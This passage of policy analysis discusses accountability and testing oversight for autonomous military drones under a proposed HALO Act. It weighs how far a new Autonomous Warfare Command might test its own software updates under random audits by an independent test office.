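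The HALO Act's rule on accountability could add to the pressure. It defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. If Autonomous Warfare Command operated the drones, the designated commander might be its four-star commander. The officer answerable for an attack would then also lead the organisation that bought the weapon, and possibly the one that tested it.

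The command could run the routine tests without having the final say on them. Its testers could check every update, while the operational test office kept a hidden dataset and re-examined a random selection of updates. If the office audited 5 of 52 weekly updates and always recognised a bad one, it would still miss a single bad update 90% of the time. If ten of the 52 were bad, it would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. Random audits would therefore be better at exposing a command that often passed poor updates than at stopping one dangerous release. The office would need to check any change to what a weapon recognises as a target before units used the new version.

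Congress can decide how much of the testing to put under the new commander when it considers the command's powers. If it doesn't, Hegseth will decide how much to delegate, within the limits of existing law.
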